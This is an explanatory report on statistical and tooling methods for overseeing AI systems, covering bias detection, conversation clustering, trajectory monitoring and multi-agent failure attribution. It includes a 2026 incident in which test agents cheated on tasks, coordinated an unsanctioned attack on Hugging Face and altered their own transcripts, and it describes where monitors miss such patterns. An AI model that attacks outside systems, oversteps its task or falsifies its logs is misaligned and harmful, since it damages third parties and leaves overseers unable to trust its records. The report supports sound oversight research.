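n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.197) / 0.03² ≈ 3,550

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent in a two-sided test, which looks for a gap in either direction. Using 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many applicants.

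A company with only 500 applicants in each group would detect the three-point gap about 18 per cent of the time. An observed gap would have to be at least 5.6 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result would overstate the bias.

The technician can do better by comparing the fit scores themselves, because an invitation shows only whether a score was high enough, not how high it was. If the scores in both groups form bell curves of the same width and the company invites everyone above a cutoff, the gap in invitations corresponds to a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations in the average score. Detecting that difference takes about 2,000 applicants per group.

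### When the total misleads

Combining data can also create a gap between groups. Suppose the company invites 40 per cent of applicants for warehouse jobs and 20 per cent of applicants for office jobs, whatever their first language. If half of the native speakers apply for warehouse jobs but only 35 per cent of the others do, the overall invitation rates are 30 and 27 per cent. The gap is as large as before, although the company invites both groups at the same rate for each type of job.

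Combining data can also hide a real gap. In the table below, non-native speakers do worse in both kinds of job but better overall, because most of them apply for the kind where invitations are common. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

| | Native speakers invited | Non-native speakers invited |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 200 of 500 (40%) | 288 of 800 (36%) |
| Office jobs | 100 of 500 (20%) | 32 of 200 (16%) |
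| All jobs | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

Splitting the data can hide discrimination, so overseers shouldn't always do it. If applicants choose their own jobs, comparing them within each job makes sense. But if the software steers non-native speakers towards certain jobs, the steering may itself be the discrimination, and a comparison within jobs would conceal it. Similarly, the technician might find no gap when comparing only applicants with equally accurate transcripts, even though inaccurate transcripts are how this system puts non-native speakers at a disadvantage. The technician can't tell which comparison is right from the numbers alone and has to know how the system produces its scores.

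Splitting the data also leaves fewer people in each group. Even with an unlimited number of native speakers for comparison, the technician would need about 1,720 people in a subgroup to detect a fall from 30 to 27 per cent. If the subgroup makes up 2 per cent of applicants, reaching that number would take about 86,000 applications.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The technician can use a stricter limit of 0.25 per cent for each test, but this raises the required sample from 3,550 to about 6,760 per group.

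Testing the same growing dataset repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. A technician who tests for a gap ten times at regular intervals, each time at the 5 per cent level, has about a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Testing at about the 1 per cent level each time lowers that chance to 5 per cent. Sequential methods such as CUSUM also account for repeated testing.

### Clustering conversations

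A comparison of invitation rates answers a question that someone has already thought to ask. The overseers of a general-purpose chatbot can't list every harmful pattern in advance. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find unexpected patterns in conversations with its chatbot, Claude. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private information.
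2. **Group.** Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into clusters around central points.
3. **Describe.** Another model reads a sample of answers from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
4. **Organise.** The tool arranges the clusters from broad topics to narrow ones, and an analyst explores them on a map.

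To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster whose summary contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff found coordinated abuse when they investigated, and removed the accounts. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it also caught schemes whose varied wording would have evaded a search for matching text.

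Anthropic used the same method to look for faults in its automated monitors. For each cluster, it compared how often its safety classifiers flagged conversations with how concerning a language model judged them to be. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and conversations about the combat statistics of monsters in *Dungeons & Dragons*. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. Clusters of such errors give engineers something specific to fix, even when a single error, such as one wrongly flagged CV, looks random.

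People at Anthropic checked the steps by hand. They judged 96 per cent of 200 conversation summaries accurate and found that about 3 per cent of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there. In a test of the whole process, Clio sorted 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages into 20 known topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On synthetic conversations about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84 per cent. Claude wrote the synthetic conversations and also helped to sort them, which may have made the task easier than sorting real ones.

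High average accuracy also says little about rare categories, for the same reason that most flags for rare faults can be false.

Clio can miss small patterns. If a service has 100 million conversations a month and 2,000 of them belong to one fraud, a random sample of a million would contain about 20 of those, too few to form a cluster if the minimum size is 50. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

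Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has begun to let outside researchers design studies with it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns of several further failures:

- If a question asks what went wrong in a conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", the model will name a problem even when the conversation was fine.
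- The instructions for writing cluster titles slightly favour clear descriptions of harm, and Claude tends to assume the worst. It may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".
- Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a difference in size between clusters may be chance.
- Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10 per cent of conversations cover several topics.

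The accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. In that study, nobody validated the tool for judging Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and to use the clusters to understand what each category contains.

### Summaries of summaries

Clustering by similarity can put the parts of a scheme in different groups if they look different from each other. Hierarchical summarisation can keep them together, because a language model summarises each interaction and a model then reads the summaries together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes how Anthropic applied this to computer use, a capability launched in October 2024 that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer.

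Suppose an account's agent clicks on 200 advertisements in a day. If the record of each interaction is 5,000 words long, an overseer would have to read a million words. Summarizing each record in 50 words reduces the total to 10,000, which a model can process at once. The model might then detect that the account clicked on 200 advertisements and never bought anything, a pattern that no individual summary contains.

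This works best for patterns that repeat. If each summary has a 90 per cent chance of mentioning the click, about 180 of the 200 will mention it. But if the only evidence of wrongdoing is one sentence in one interaction, and each of the two levels of summary has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it, it reaches the overseer only 81 per cent of the time.

Summaries can also omit the same detail every time. A single click shows no sign of fraud, so a model that summarizes each click separately may write "tested a web page" in all 200 summaries. Reading more of the summaries would not reveal what the clicks had in common.

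Sumers and colleagues call the method promising but say it is early research with room to improve. The manual check of Clio gives some indication of how well a first level of summaries can work. The summaries failed mainly in long conversations on several topics, where they sometimes left out some of the user's requests. An agent's task can be longer and more varied than most chats, so Clio's 96 per cent accuracy may overstate how accurate summaries of agents' tasks would be.

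Overseers can test the method by comparing summaries with the raw records behind them. They need to include reassuring summaries in the sample, because checking only the alarming ones would reveal false alarms but not misses.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

When an agent works alone for hours or days, a single task can contain enough steps to hide a harmful pattern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company began monitoring whole trajectories before restoring limited access. OpenAI says developers must ask whether each action is allowed and also "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

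A trajectory can be informative even when each step is weak evidence. Suppose an agent leaks confidential data in one trajectory in 2,000, and a particular trajectory contains 40 steps that are each 1.2 times as likely in a leak as in proper work. One such step raises the probability of a leak from 0.05 to 0.06 per cent, which would not justify an alarm. If the steps are independent, the 40 steps together multiply the odds by about 1,470 (1.2⁴⁰), and the probability rises to 42 per cent. The true probability would usually be lower because real steps depend on each other. For example, an agent that opens a folder will often open the files in it.

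The order of steps can also matter. An agent that opens the customer list and then uploads a file may have leaked the list, but one that uploads the file first has not. A monitor that only adds up the risk scores of individual steps would treat the two trajectories alike.

A monitor can stop a leak only if it checks the trajectory before the agent finishes. Early checks have little evidence to go on, and each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm, as repeated tests do in the hiring case.

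OpenAI's account is good evidence that tests before deployment can miss failures in long tasks. It is weaker evidence that trajectory monitoring works, because OpenAI also built new tests from the incidents, changed the model's training to improve its behaviour and gave users more visibility and control. Any of these changes could have contributed to a later improvement.

### What population studies have found

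Aggregate tools can also show how people use a system. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups each study about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and their sizes.

A group at Stanford University found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. An overseer who read one conversation could see that its task was consequential, but not that most conversations involved such tasks.

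With 250,000 conversations, chance would move these percentages by only about 0.2 points. Errors in Claude's judgement could move them far more. If Claude recognised 90 per cent of consequential tasks but wrongly gave that label to 20 per cent of the others, a true share of 45 per cent would appear as 51.5 per cent (0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 20). A larger sample would not correct this error. Poorly worded questions cause similar errors, which are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations. They first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there gave misleading categories for Claude's users.

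Researchers at the University of Oxford looked for relationships between Claude's behaviour and people's feelings. Early results suggest that users tend to be more positive when Claude is warm and to push back when it refuses or disagrees. No single conversation can show such a relationship. The correlation also doesn't show which causes which, since friendly users may prompt warmer answers.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would have taken without AI to how long they took with Claude. Its preliminary results suggest that newer models save users more time.

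These studies measure use and experience, not rates of harm. They cover only consumer accounts, so they may not describe how companies use Claude. Anthropic strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is, partly because the tool tends to overstate problems. A credible estimate would need a clear definition of the harm, a "none" category, and people to check a sample of the judgements against the conversations.

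### Delay and loss of detail

One objection to aggregate monitoring is that it comes too late for the people the system has already harmed. By the time 3,550 non-native speakers have applied to the company, they have lost more than 100 invitations (3,550 × 0.03). The statistics also don't identify who lost them. About 2,590 of these applicants were rejected, and only about 4 per cent of those would have been invited without the bias.

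Gaube and colleagues' framework is consistent with part of this objection, since its systemic oversight is meant to prevent future harm. But the company can still help some of the earlier applicants if it has kept their recordings. It doesn't need to know which rejections were wrong, because people can reassess all 2,590.

Controlled tests can find some biases much sooner. A tester could record the same answers in two accents and compare the scores. Suppose the average difference is again 0.09 standard deviations, and the difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 90 pairs of recordings would then give the same 80 per cent chance of detection, because each pair differs only in accent. But such a test can reveal only a bias that the tester has thought of. Tamkin and colleagues give this as a reason to study real use as well.

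Another objection is that aggregation gives up detail to protect privacy and may provide too little of both. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues' automated privacy auditor found private information in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, 1.5 per cent of individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the 2026 studies, without success. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports recovering private facts from up to 65 per cent of synthetic medical chats in tests on a local copy of Clio, though from only 2 per cent when the copy used Claude models to process 100,000 chats.

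Stronger privacy protection would hide more detail. The Imperial team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will make such links harder but also hide more small patterns. Differential privacy, a formal guarantee that one person's data hardly affects the published result, usually works by adding random noise. An error of 20 conversations makes little difference to a cluster of 5,000 but could make the count for a cluster of 50 too unreliable to use.

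Anthropic handles the conflict by applying different privacy rules to outside research and abuse detection. Outside researchers receive only clusters that have passed every privacy check. When Anthropic uses the tool to look for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Staff needed this access to remove the spam accounts. Because aggregation no longer hides individuals in these searches, users' privacy depends on Anthropic's control over who sees the results.

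## Signals distributed across components and agents

An aggregate statistic can show that a system has a fault without showing which component caused it. A fault often starts in one component and becomes visible in another, and the evidence connecting the two may be spread across several logs. When several AI agents work together, the evidence may also be split between their records.

### The five layers of a production system

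The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues divides a production system into five layers. A fault in one layer can cause errors in another. For example, a shop might use an AI agent to answer customers' questions about their orders. If an engineer accidentally sets the agent's copy of the order records to update nightly instead of hourly, the agent will tell customers who ask about an order they placed that morning that it doesn't exist.

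| Layer | What it contains | What its own monitor shows after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Collection and preparation of data for the model | Order records are complete and correctly formatted |
| Inference | The path from a prepared input to the model's output | Answers agree with the records the model received |
| Agentic | Planning, memory and the use of tools over several steps | Every search of the order records runs without an error |
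| Serving infrastructure | The computers, networks and storage that run the system | Servers are available and respond quickly |
| Application and business | The setting in which people use the outputs | Complaints and repeat enquiries rise |

The fault is in the preprocessing layer, but the only symptom appears in the application layer. An overseer who sees the complaints might suspect the model because it produced the false answers, but replacing the model would not help. A check on the age of the order records would have caught the fault at its source.

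Only eight of the review's 94 sources cover monitoring at four of these five layers, and none covers all five. Inference gets the most attention and serving infrastructure the least. The most common complaint, found in 31 sources, is that the cause of a fault is hard to isolate across components. Software does most of the detection and alerting, but people still do much of the investigation.

The agentic layer exists only in systems built on generative AI, so a source about a credit-scoring model could cover four layers at most. Some of the eight sources may therefore cover every layer their systems have. However, five of the eight are commercial monitoring tools, and a tool that collects data from four layers doesn't necessarily connect that data. It might show the late order records and the complaints on separate charts.

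### Traces and shared identifiers

A trace records the path that one request takes through a system. When a customer's message arrives, the first component gives it an identifier. Each later component passes the identifier on and writes it beside everything it logs about that message. Every logged operation, or span, also has a start time, an end time and the identifier of the operation that triggered it, so software can assemble the spans into a tree. In the shop, an engineer could follow a complaint back to the false answer, then to the search behind it, and then to a copy of the records made the night before.

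Without a shared identifier, engineers have to match log entries by time. Suppose the system handles 20 messages a second and the components' clocks disagree by up to half a second. Each entry in one log could then match about 20 entries in the next. Across five logs, a single message has about 160,000 (20⁴) possible chains of entries.

Storing every trace is expensive, so companies often keep only a sample. If five components each keep a random tenth of their entries independently, all five keep their entries for only one message in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If the first component selects the messages and passes each decision on with the identifier, the company gets a complete trace of one message in ten for the same storage cost. Some systems wait until a request has finished and keep every trace that contains an error. This method doesn't help with a silent failure such as the shop's, because no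 component reports an error.

A trace shows what happened and in what order, but this is not enough to establish a cause. The engineer still has to compare traces of false answers with traces of correct ones and find what differs.

### Why logs remain fragmented

Different teams often run different components, each with its own log and format. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 30 sources report organisational problems such as unclear responsibilities and isolated teams, almost as many as report trouble isolating causes. The two problems are connected because a fault that crosses from one team's component into another's may have no obvious owner. Rao and colleagues note that messages between distant components take time to arrive, so no one can record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant.

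The difficulty is greater when the components belong to different firms. The shop might rent its model from a developer, run its software on a cloud provider's computers and buy its search tool from a third company. The developer can see the request and the answer but not the complaint that followed. That goes to the shop, which can't see what happened inside the developer's servers. Rao and colleagues describe legal barriers to joining these records. Activity logs may contain personal data that a firm can't lawfully share without consent, and firms may have promised their business customers not to share them. Much of the information is also commercially valuable.

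The firms could share an identifier without sharing their logs. The shop would send the developer the identifier of a false answer, and the developer would look it up in its own records. This requires a common format, and one workshop participant called for a standard across providers. Identifiers for AI agents are not yet standardised either. They also carry a privacy risk, since the times and details of an agent's activities can reveal its user even if the identifier does not. An organisation also has no log of what its employees do with AI services on their personal accounts.

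### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the reports to three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and offers it through its own service and two cloud platforms, so the symptoms varied between users.

| Bug | Began | Effect | Models affected | Fix or rollback |
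|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler error | 25–26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 and 12 September |

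The routing error was in the serving infrastructure, but it showed up as poor answers. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with such an ordinary change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

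A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30 per cent of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even at a constant error rate of 0.8 per cent, a user who sent 45 independent requests would have had a 30 per cent chance of at least one going to the wrong kind (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). But the requests were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

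The overlap made each bug harder to isolate. When engineers fixed the misconfigured servers on 2 September, the other two bugs remained, so continuing complaints could have made a successful fix look like a failure. The compiler error could disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt might work on one attempt and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the error until engineers removed the workaround, so part of the evidence lay in a change from eight months earlier.

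Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to find the causes. Its evaluations were noisy and did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company also lacked a clear way to connect complaints to recent changes. Linking each complaint to the server, hardware and software version that produced the response might have helped, though only for users who complained.

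Anthropic has since promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on live systems and to develop better tools for investigating users' reports. The postmortem is the company's own account, published within days of the last fixes, so it contains no evidence of whether these measures work.

### Combining weak signals from many components

Traces are less useful when no component departs far enough from normal to attract attention. Suppose a company monitors 100 components. It converts each reading into a score z that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the component is healthy, and raises an alarm if any score exceeds 3. A faulty update then raises every score by 0.3 on average. No single component looks abnormal, but an overseer can combine the scores:

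combined score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀₀) / √100

If the noise in the components is independent, the combined score also has a standard deviation of 1. The update raises its mean to 3.0 (100 × 0.3 / 10), because the shifts add up while the noise partly cancels.

Noise that the components share does not cancel. Heavy traffic, for instance, might raise all the scores at once. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their sum is about 33 (√(100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1)) instead of 10, so the total shift of 30 is only about 0.9 standard deviations. Adding components would hardly help, because the shift can't exceed about 0.95 standard deviations (0.3/√0.1). An overseer who kept dividing by 10 would see a combined score above 3 about 18 per cent of the time when nothing was wrong. It is better to measure the shared cause, such as traffic, and subtract its effect before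 combining the scores.

Combining scores can also hide a fault. If one component shifts by 3 and the other 99 are healthy, the combined score rises by only 0.3. The table compares the two rules for independent noise, with the combined score's limit set to give both rules the same false-alarm rate.

| Situation | Chance that any single score exceeds 3 | Chance that the combined score exceeds 1.15 |
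|---|---|---|
| No fault | 13% | 13% |
| All 100 components shift by 0.3 | 29% | 97% |
| One component shifts by 3 | 56% | 20% |

A false-alarm rate of 13 per cent would be too high for frequent checks. At stricter limits, neither rule is better for both faults still, so a company concerned about both needs both rules.

Many components send only flags to a central point, which discards most of the evidence about a widespread fault. With a local threshold of 3, the faulty update raises the expected number of flags from 0.14 to 0.35, which nobody would notice. If each component instead reports only whether its score is above 0, the expected number of such reports rises from 50 to about 62. The typical chance variation is 5, so the shift is about 2.4 standard deviations. A yes or no from each component therefore preserves most of the evidence if the company chooses the threshold for the group.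 The same threshold would be useless as a local alarm, since a healthy component would exceed it half the time.

The theory of distributed detection covers how separate sensors should decide what to report when they can send only a little information to a central point. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) showed that the best threshold for each sensor depends on the thresholds of the others. A company may therefore be poor at detecting faults that its teams share if each team tunes its own alerts to avoid false alarms.

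Between a fault in every component and a fault in just one, there are faults that affect a few. Donoho and Jin (2004) studied a statistic for such sparse signals in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*. Each score is first converted into a p-value, which is the probability that a healthy component would score at least as high. The statistic then compares the number of components below a cutoff with the number expected by chance:

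HC(c) = (number of p-values below c − nc) / √(nc(1 − c))

Higher criticism counts the components with p-values below a cutoff and measures, in standard deviations, how far that count exceeds the number expected if all were healthy. It takes the largest excess over a range of cutoffs. Suppose five of 100 components shift by 2.5 standard deviations. The combined score rises by only 1.25 standard deviations. But about 3.8 components would be expected to have a p-value below 1 per cent, compared with one if all were healthy. That excess is about 2.8 standard deviations. The advantage of higher criticism is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because trying many cutoffs creates more chances of a false alarm. Correlated noise can also cause false alarms, since one burst of traffic can push several healthy components past the cutoff together.

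### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents with different roles pass work to each other. For example, one agent might plan a trip, another search for flights and a third book them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) closely studied 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. When coordination is poor, one agent may ignore what another has said or withhold information that another needs. An overseer who reads only the record of the agent that lacked the information may see a decision that was sensible given what that agent knew.

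A taxonomy classifies failures by type, but repairing a system also requires knowing where the failure happened. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step at which correcting a mistake would have made the task succeed. Language models were then tested on identifying both from the logs. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

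Later work improved on these scores. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) had a model reason about what would have happened if a suspected step had gone differently. This method found the right step in about 47 per cent of logs from automatically generated systems and 29 per cent of logs from hand-built ones, compared with 17 and 12 per cent for its baseline. In another benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), models had to give both the type and the location of errors in 148 traces, and the best scored 11 per cent. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do.

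The definition of a decisive step also works poorly when correcting any one of several steps would prevent the failure. Suppose one agent reports a parcel's weight in pounds, and a later agent assumes the figure is in kilograms. Correcting either step would prevent the failure, so the first agent's step counts as decisive only because it came earlier. An engineer might do better to blame neither agent and fix the format in which the agents exchange weights.

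Engineers can test whether a step caused a failure by correcting that step and rerunning the rest of the task. Because agents are non-deterministic, one successful rerun proves little. If the correction raises the success rate from 30 to 70 per cent, engineers need about 21 runs with the correction and 21 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Testing every step of a 50-step task this way would take more than 1,000 runs. Reruns are impossible or unsafe when the agents' actions affect the outside world, as a payment does.

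### Measuring coordination between agents

Agents coordinate when their actions depend on each other. If they exchange messages that overseers can read, the overseers can count who writes to whom and who acts on it. Otherwise they have to infer coordination from the actions. One measure is mutual information, which is how much the action of agent A reduces uncertainty about the action of agent B:

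I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Suppose two purchasing agents each buy on half of all days, apparently at random. Their mutual information is 0 if they act independently and 1 bit if they always buy on the same days. Each agent's own record looks the same in both cases, so an overseer can detect the coordination only by comparing the records. If the coordination is weaker, and the agents make the same choice on 60 per cent of days instead of the 50 per cent expected by chance, the overseer needs about 194 days of records for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

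Dependence between two agents does not prove that they communicate. Both might buy when the price falls, so the overseer should compare their choices on days with similar prices. Comparing pairs can also miss coordination among larger groups. Suppose two agents decide whether to buy by separate coin flips, and a third buys only when exactly one of them does. Any two of the three then look independent, but the number of buyers each day is always zero or two.

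In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied measures of this kind to groups of agents that played a guessing game without talking to each other. When the agents had distinct personas and instructions to consider what the others might do, they tended to take complementary roles. The game was simple, and the same approach would be much harder to apply to a large system. A system of 1,200 agents has 719,400 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5 per cent level would produce about 36,000 false alarms. The measures also cannot distinguish harmful coordination from the cooperation that a multi-agent system is supposed to have.

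### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, and meant them to work in isolation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

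The evidence was split between firms as well as agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Individual transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning, contained warnings serious enough to give an overseer reason to stop that agent. In the typical case METR describes, an agent whose task was impossible to solve as intended looked for a way to cheat, found the message board and joined the attack, although it recognised that this was outside its task. The faulty update in the example of 100 components was different because no part looked abnormal.

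Other facts emerged only when METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them:

- **The division of labour.** One agent found working login details and later a first weakness in Hugging Face's systems. Another reproduced the weakness and posted its results, and hundreds more then switched to the attack. Later that day, a third gained much deeper access.
- **The chain of command.** One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active. Others passed parts of their assignments on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that descended from this one agent.
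- **The purpose of some failures.** Some agents agreed to risky experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, and several crashed. Judged by its result alone, such a run would look like an ordinary failure. The board showed that other agents had used it to learn how to cheat.
- **The scale.** Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined it.

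Joining the records was difficult for the same reasons as in ordinary systems. The agents chose their own names, and until its third visit METR thought one of these names, "PHASEONE", referred to a project phase. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the times and check its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Most of the 1.2 million entries that METR examined from the board were fragments of about 6,000 files, and the fragments meant little until someone reassembled them.

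The choice of records also affected what the investigators could see. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added 1,196 found by searching for contact with the message board. METR expanded and revised its report substantially as it received more data. To estimate how much was still missing, it picked 100 messages at random and searched its transcripts for the actions that had produced them. It concluded that the transcripts contained slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

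Agents had also altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so that they showed a different command from the one that ran, or a false result. The alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A trace is weaker evidence if the agents it describes can change it. The message board gave METR a second record of some of the same events, but METR could not completely rule out changes to that record either.

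The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could check only part of this work by hand.

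METR received no payment for the investigation, but it used free computing credits worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that it marked in the text any removal that affected information important to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the report can't show whether a monitor that read each transcript separately would have stopped the attack, or whether OpenAI would have needed one that compared agents.

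## Choosing which signals to show

METR's investigators could spend days reconstructing what the agents had done, with other AI agents to help them read. The overseers of a running system often have only minutes, and time spent on one signal can't be spent on another, so someone has to choose which signals they see. Three simple rules are to show everything, show only exceptions, or show only what could change a decision.

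### Three rules for selecting signals

The best argument for showing everything is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a system might fail. At Three Mile Island, the temperature of a pipe was better evidence about the stuck valve than the light designed to show the valve's status. An expert looking at a particular case also knows things about it that the display's designer did not.

But experts have limited time. A dashboard with 60 charts that refresh every hour shows 480 readings in an eight-hour shift, or one a minute. The experts will have to ignore most of them, so they still filter the signals, but in a hurry and without recording what they left out.

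Showing only exceptions saves most of this time, because most outputs are acceptable. The rule works well if unusual behaviour is usually harmful and normal behaviour rarely is, but neither condition holds reliably for learned systems. If a hiring system has been biased since its first day, its biased decisions are normal by its own standard. With enough data, almost any change is also statistically exceptional. If a classifier handles a million messages a month, a rise in its error rate from 2.00 to 2.06 per cent is about three standard errors, but few companies would act on it. Naveed and colleagues list this excessive sensitivity at large scale among the unsolved problems of drift detection.

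The third rule is to show the signals that could change the overseer's decision. If a company would retrain its classifier at an error rate of 3 per cent, the overseer needs to know whether the rate has reached 3 per cent, and a rise to 2.06 per cent would not affect the decision. This ties each signal to the purpose of oversight, which is to reduce harm. However, someone must know the possible decisions and their consequences beforehand, and the rule gives little guidance on faults that nobody has anticipated.

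### The value of a signal

Decision theory offers a way to apply the third rule with numbers:

value of a signal = expected loss without it − expected loss with it − cost of the attention it takes

Both expected losses assume that the overseer makes the best use of the signals available.

Suppose an AI system prepares a company's payments to suppliers in batches, and 1 per cent of batches are faulty. A faulty batch costs €1,000 if it goes out. An overseer can pause a batch for a full check, which costs €50 and always prevents the loss. Pausing therefore pays only if the probability of a fault is above 5 per cent (50/1,000). Without any signal, the best policy is never to pause, and the expected loss is €10 per batch.

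Signal A flags 80 per cent of faulty batches and 5 per cent of sound ones. It flags 5.75 per cent of all batches, and 13.9 per cent of the flagged batches are faulty, so the overseer should pause every flagged batch. Averaged over all batches, the pauses cost €2.88 per batch (0.0575 × €50) and the missed faults cost €2.00 (0.002 × €1,000). This reduces the expected loss from €10 to about €4.90 per batch.

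Signal B also flags 80 per cent of faulty batches, but it flags 20 per cent of sound ones. A flag raises the probability of a fault from 1 to 3.9 per cent, which is still below 5 per cent, so the overseer should let the batch go out with or without a flag. Because signal B by itself never changes the decision, it has no value on its own, and its value is negative once the company counts the time people spend reading it.

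The table shows what happens when the company combines signals. "Independent" means that the signals make their mistakes independently of each other.

| Signals shown | Best response | Expected loss per batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never pause | €10.00 |
| A | Pause on a flag | €4.88 |
| B | Never pause | €10.00 |
| A and an exact copy of A | Pause on a flag | €4.88 |
| Two independent signals like A | Pause if both flag | €4.04 |
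| A and B, independent | Pause if both flag | €4.42 |
| Two independent signals like B | Pause if both flag | €5.90 |
| A and B in one alarm that doesn't show which of them flagged | Never pause | €10.00 |

An exact copy of signal A adds nothing, and even an independent second signal as good as A saves only another €0.83 per batch. If checking the second signal costs more than that, the company should leave it out.

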